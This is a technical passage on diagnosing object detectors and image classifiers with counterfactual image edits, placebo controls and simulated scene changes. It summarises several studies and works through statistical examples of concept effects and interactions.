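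Comparing two versions of the same images also makes the estimate more precise. If the detector misses 24 targets only in the placebo version and 6 only in the erased version, the miss rates differ by 9 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 14 points. With two separate sets of 200 images and the same miss rates, the interval would be about 1 to 17 points.

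In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to put unusual objects on roads and tested whether detectors such as Grounding DINO found them. They also ran several controls with edits that added no real object, to see whether traces of editing were enough to trigger a detection.

| Edit | Images in which Grounding DINO reported an object |
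|---|---|
| Plain white oval | 175 of 179 |
| Plain grey oval | 162 of 179 |
| Patch of road copied from elsewhere in the scene | 1 of 16 |
| Original object painted out by the generator | 0 of 21 |

The copied patches also had cut edges, so the detector probably responded more to the ovals' contrast with the road than to the edges. In the last row, the repainted area didn't trigger false alarms. This is reassuring for experiments that erase a concept, but the sample was only 21 images and the result doesn't cover missed objects. A placebo for those would have to measure whether the repainting changed the detection of something nearby.

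The same study shows that an object's position can matter more than what the object is, so a placebo should be close to the concept's original position. Mütze and colleagues made four sets of edited images, placing 20 different generated objects at the same spot in each scene. The scenes with the most misses were nearly the same in all four sets, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. When they then moved objects around a scene, Grounding DINO repeatedly missed them in certain areas, even when every object was a robot.

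### One change in a simulated street

A driving simulator avoids most problems with editing because it renders the whole scene, including shadows and reflections, again after a change. Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Scene BERT*, made one change in each of 10,000 simulated scenes and reran a Faster R-CNN detector. A change might turn a car into a bicycle, rotate a vehicle or alter the weather. To keep the changes plausible, they used a model that had learned which scene descriptions were likely.

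Each scene's score is the average of confidence multiplied by IoU across all its boxes. The table shows how often a scene scored at least 0.2 lower with the named vehicle or weather than without it.

| Vehicle or weather | Number of changes | Share with a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 123 | 24.4% |
| Dark and cloudy | 36 | 19.4% |
| Cybertruck | 94 | 6.4% |
| Citroën C3 | 188 | 1.6% |
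| Mercedes | 206 | 1.0% |

The ordinary-car swaps in the last two rows serve as an approximate placebo, though the experiment had no formal one. They also change the pixels of one vehicle, but they rarely affected the result. Swapping a vehicle is therefore unlikely to explain the much higher rate for bicycles.

However, the detector should also find the new bicycle, and the score covers the whole scene, so the drop could come from missing the bicycle or from missing something near it. Resnick and colleagues also point out that the original car may have hidden another vehicle. They write that they have probably not found the exact causes, only narrowed them down.

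In a follow-up test on larger sets of scenes with each feature, the detectors did very badly on bicycles, as expected, but well in dark, cloudy weather. That weather had caused a large drop in only 7 of 36 cases in the original experiment, and a result based on so few edits needed a second test.

Retraining with 250 added scenes from the difficult groups improved detection in ordinary scenes as much as adding 20,000 more ordinary scenes did. The method is therefore useful for choosing training data even when the reason for a failure is unclear.

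### Hiding a cue in a photograph

Photographs can't be rendered again, so the simplest edit is to cover the concept. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automated this for models whose internals are unavailable. Their method uses a vision-language model to retrieve 50 images that show a concept and to find the patches that match its name, typically about 7% of the image. It hides those patches by blurring, blanking or recolouring them, using whichever of seven fillings best removes the concept. The effect in one image is

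effect = probability of the class in the original − probability with the concept hidden

For three classifiers, the method's rankings of concepts had a correlation with reference rankings of between 0.42 and 0.62 on photographs of faces and between 0.26 and 0.34 on everyday scenes. The older methods tested reached at most 0.32 on faces and 0.21 on scenes.

The reference rankings also came from hiding concepts, but with outlines from annotators or a segmentation model. The correlations therefore show how well the automatic method finds the right regions, but not whether the probability drops because the concept is gone or because of the patch covering it. To distinguish these causes, the method would need a placebo.

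The method also divides the average effect by its standard deviation, to give less weight to noisy concepts. This can give a low score to a concept that matters greatly in a few images. If hiding a concept lowers the probability by 0.5 in one image in ten and has no effect in the rest, the average is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.15 and the final score is 0.33. A steadier effect with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.05 would score 1. For rare failures, the differences for individual images are more informative than this score.

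Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, reported much larger effects of misleading cues, but mostly without editing images. Their tool, SpurLens, uses GPT-4 to list things that often accompany an object, then uses a detector to rank photographs by how clearly each cue appears. The researchers asked vision-language models whether the object was present in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO for four models, all now old.

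| Model | Object present: cue / no cue | Object absent: cue / no cue | Object's patches removed: cue / no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.5% / 81.5% | 11.7% / 1.6% | 33.6% / 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.8% / 82.0% | 16.1% / 3.0% | 34.1% / 14.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.3% / 81.5% | 20.4% / 2.8% | 38.6% / 16.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% / 69.7% | 9.8% / 1.1% | Not tested |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gap in the first column as the result of removing cues, but they compared different photographs with and without each cue instead of editing the cue out of the same photograph. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as sorting COCO by typical companions. They also report the cue with the largest gap for each object, which exaggerates the average. The gaps were still larger than the largest gap from several random rankings, so chance alone doesn't explain them.

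The last column does involve an edit. The researchers removed the object's patches from the model's input and asked whether the object was there. This tests whether the surroundings alone are enough for a "yes". Even without the cue, the models answered "yes" far more often than for ordinary photographs without the object. Either the remaining surroundings suggested the object or the gap in the input confused the models. The gap also has the shape of the object. Removing patches of the same shape from photographs that never contained the object would show how much the gap contributes.

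### Editing the network's representation

Editing the classifier's internal representation of an image takes less work than editing the image itself. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) starts with a misclassified image and a bank of about 170 concepts, each represented by a concept activation vector. The method searches for a small combination of these vectors that corrects the label when added to the representation. It can't add a concept already in the image or remove one that is absent. If adding "stripes" changes the label from "hunting dog" to "zebra", the method attributes the error to faint stripes.

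Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 classifiers with planted correlations, such as one whose training images always showed dogs in snow. When these classifiers mislabeled images that lacked the planted concept, the method ranked that concept among its top three explanations for 95% of the errors. For a classifier trained without the correlation, the figure was 4%. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong shortcut when the right concept is in its concept bank. When the concept was left out of the bank, the method named similar or co-occurring concepts instead.

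A successful correction doesn't show what would happen if the image itself changed. Like any concept activation vector, the one for "snow" may also represent things that usually accompany snow, such as brightness.

The method also can't distinguish errors caused by a shortcut from errors caused by unfamiliar input. In one test, a classifier trained only on frontal chest X-rays made errors on 150 images taken from the side. For all 150, the method identified the side view as the concept whose removal would help most. This was correct, but the classifier hadn't learned any association with side views because its training data contained none.

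### Generating the scene from a description

Image generators can produce scenes that no one has photographed, but they may also change things the researcher didn't ask them to. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. That result alone doesn't show that the grass caused the failures, because the generator may have changed something else as well.

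ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, whereas the generated ones were almost always empty. Vendrow and colleagues therefore had the generator learn a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's training images. On images generated with the new word for "plate", accuracy was 90% in ordinary scenes and 75% in the grass. For empty plates it was 6%. They confirmed the result by photographing a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass. Grass caused some errors, but the missing food caused most of the original failure.

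Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, tested vehicle detectors on generated aerial images. They made 5,453 images covering different types of place, seasons and weather, and edited some to fill gaps in the collection. The detectors repeatedly did worst on urban and industrial scenes, and the pattern closely matched their results on real images. Adding real photographs of the categories they did poorly on to the training data improved AP by up to 13%.

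Generated scenes can thus predict where a detector will fail, but they provide weaker evidence about why, because Panev and colleagues compared groups of images rather than edited pairs. Choosing the attributes in the descriptions at random helps balance season and weather between urban and desert scenes, but it doesn't balance features the generator adds to every city, such as tall buildings and their shadows.

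### Checking what the edit changed

Edits can fail to produce the intended change. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to replace seals with boats in 44 photographs, but only 20 of the results contained a plausible boat. The detector labelled 10 of those 20 boats as seals. The reported success rate of 59% for removing the seal detection covers all 44 images, so it doesn't measure how the detector responds to boats. In one example, two similar replacements gave opposite results, with no detection for one and a confidence of 0.45 for the other. Making several versions of each edit with different random seeds would show how much of an effect comes from the particular pixels generated.

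An edit may also alter the target or the rest of the scene. In *RePair* (2026), which edits images and captions to train image-search models, checkers found that 60 of 800 edits were not clearly valid. Of these, 34 did not fully make the requested change, and in 21 the image generator had rebuilt the whole scene. Only one had a visible flaw in the image, so looking for obvious artefacts would have missed nearly all the problems.

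*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks edits automatically by outlining the object that should change and requiring enough difference inside the outline and very little outside it. For detectors, a stricter version would require the target's pixels to stay identical. Copying the original pixels back outside the edited region achieves this, but it can leave a pole's shadow on a car after the pole is removed, so the edited region should include the shadow.

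Generators also tend to add whatever usually belongs in a place. *Visual Jenga* (2025) uses this tendency to infer which objects depend on one another, by masking an object and examining what a generator fills in. The tendency is a problem in a test of context, because a generator that erases a keyboard might paint another keyboard or a mouse in front of the monitor. Researchers can list the objects in both versions of an image and discard pairs that differ in more than the concept. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) edits pictures of vehicles for training and similarly removes images with new vehicles, distorted outlines or merged objects.

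Discarding images can introduce bias. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to reject pictures in which the object or the requested setting was hard to recognise. The filter kept 93% of ordinary scenes but only 60% of scenes "in the water". The rejected pictures may include those a detector would find difficult. Checking a sample of them by hand would show whether the filter removes bad edits or just hard images.

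A concept's name can also be too broad. "Pole" covers lamp posts, bollards and charging posts. If charging posts make up a tenth of all poles and raise the miss rate by 40 percentage points, and the other types have no effect, the average effect of poles is 4 points. Researchers would find the problem by editing each type of pole separately.

An edit may also make the scene unfamiliar in a way unrelated to the concept. When Resnick and colleagues replaced their plausible changes with random ones of the same kind, the share that strongly affected the detector rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. For the Mercedes, it rose from 1.0% to 3.8%, so an implausible setting can make a vehicle seem to harm detection when it doesn't.

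If a model also fails on real scenes, poor editing is less likely to explain its failures on edited ones. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted hazards into driving footage to test whether driving models would brake. To check the edits, the researchers ran a separate detector, which found 99.3% of the inserted objects. They also found that some of the same models failed to brake for real stationary vehicles. The result on real vehicles is more convincing, because a detector can find an object that looks unnatural. Grounding DINO, for example, reported nearly every white oval as an object.

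### Concepts that matter together

Changing one concept at a time can miss effects that depend on another. Suppose a detector misses 10% of cars in daylight without a pole, 12% in daylight with a pole, 14% at night without a pole and 40% at night with one. The interaction is

interaction = 40 − 12 − 14 + 10 = 24 percentage points

The pole adds 2 points in daylight and 26 at night. Someone who tested only daytime images would conclude that poles hardly matter. Testing all four combinations of pole and lighting can check for this, but the number of image versions doubles with each additional concept.

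Resnick and colleagues may have found a large interaction between two changes to a scene. In their first experiment, a Kawasaki motorcycle caused a large drop in 6.5% of cases, and dark, cloudy weather did so in 19.4%. When they changed the weather and then added the motorcycle, there was a large drop in 62.5% of 72 scenes. This pair was the worst of many, so chance probably inflates the figure somewhat. The two changes also made the scenes less realistic, and the researchers write that they don't know why the rates were so high.

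Two cues can also substitute for each other. Tokas and colleagues studied a model that outlines farm fields using one satellite image from the planting season and one from the harvest. Hiding areas of mixed cultivation in either image alone had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect. Similarly, if a detector could recognise a boat from either the water or the harbour wall, erasing one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

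### Reliance, unfamiliarity and obstruction

If erasing a pole prevents more misses than the placebo does, the pole causes misses. The reason could be reliance (here, a learned association between poles and the absence of cars), unfamiliarity or obstruction. Moving or replacing the pole can help separate these explanations.

| Edit | Reliance | Unfamiliarity | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the pole just clear of the car | Misses remain | Misses remain | Misses fall |
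| Replace it with something common beside cars that covers the same pixels | Misses fall | Misses fall | Misses remain |
| Replace it with a familiar kind of pole that covers the same pixels | Misses remain | Misses fall | Misses remain |

The table assumes that only one explanation applies. If misses fall partway after two of the edits, more than one explanation probably applies. A detector that relies on seeing road beside a car would give a different pattern. Its misses could remain after all three edits, because each edit still hides some road. The edits also cannot distinguish obstruction from reliance if the pole covers a wheel that the detector depends on.

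To choose a familiar kind of pole, researchers need to know what the training images contain. If that kind appears in thousands of images but seldom beside a car, reliance is a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity. If it hardly appears at all, unfamiliarity is more likely. Resnick and colleagues used similar information to explain their difficult groups. Bicycles were scarce in the data, and turning cars were rare because of the simulated town's layout. Large vehicles caused problems with labelling hidden objects. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test each one separately.

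The counts are less helpful when poles and cars are both common but never appear together. A low score could then mean that the detector treats the pole as evidence against a car, or that it has never processed this combination of features. The edits in the table may not distinguish these explanations.

Retraining can also help show whether a detector misses a car beside a pole because the pole is unfamiliar or because the detector associates poles with the absence of cars. Adding pictures of the pole with no cars nearby should reduce the unfamiliarity but would not weaken the association. Adding pictures of cars beside poles could help with both, as could adding pictures of boats on trailers in the boat example. Weakening the association should take more pictures if the training set is larger, because the effect depends on their share of the set.

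Resnick and colleagues added difficult vehicles to training sets of 10,000 and 85,000 ordinary scenes and found that the improvement depended on the vehicles' share of the data, not their number. This seems to favour reliance, but they trained every detector for 90,000 steps, so a smaller share also meant that the detector saw those vehicles fewer times. Repeating the experiment with training time proportional to dataset size would remove this ambiguity.
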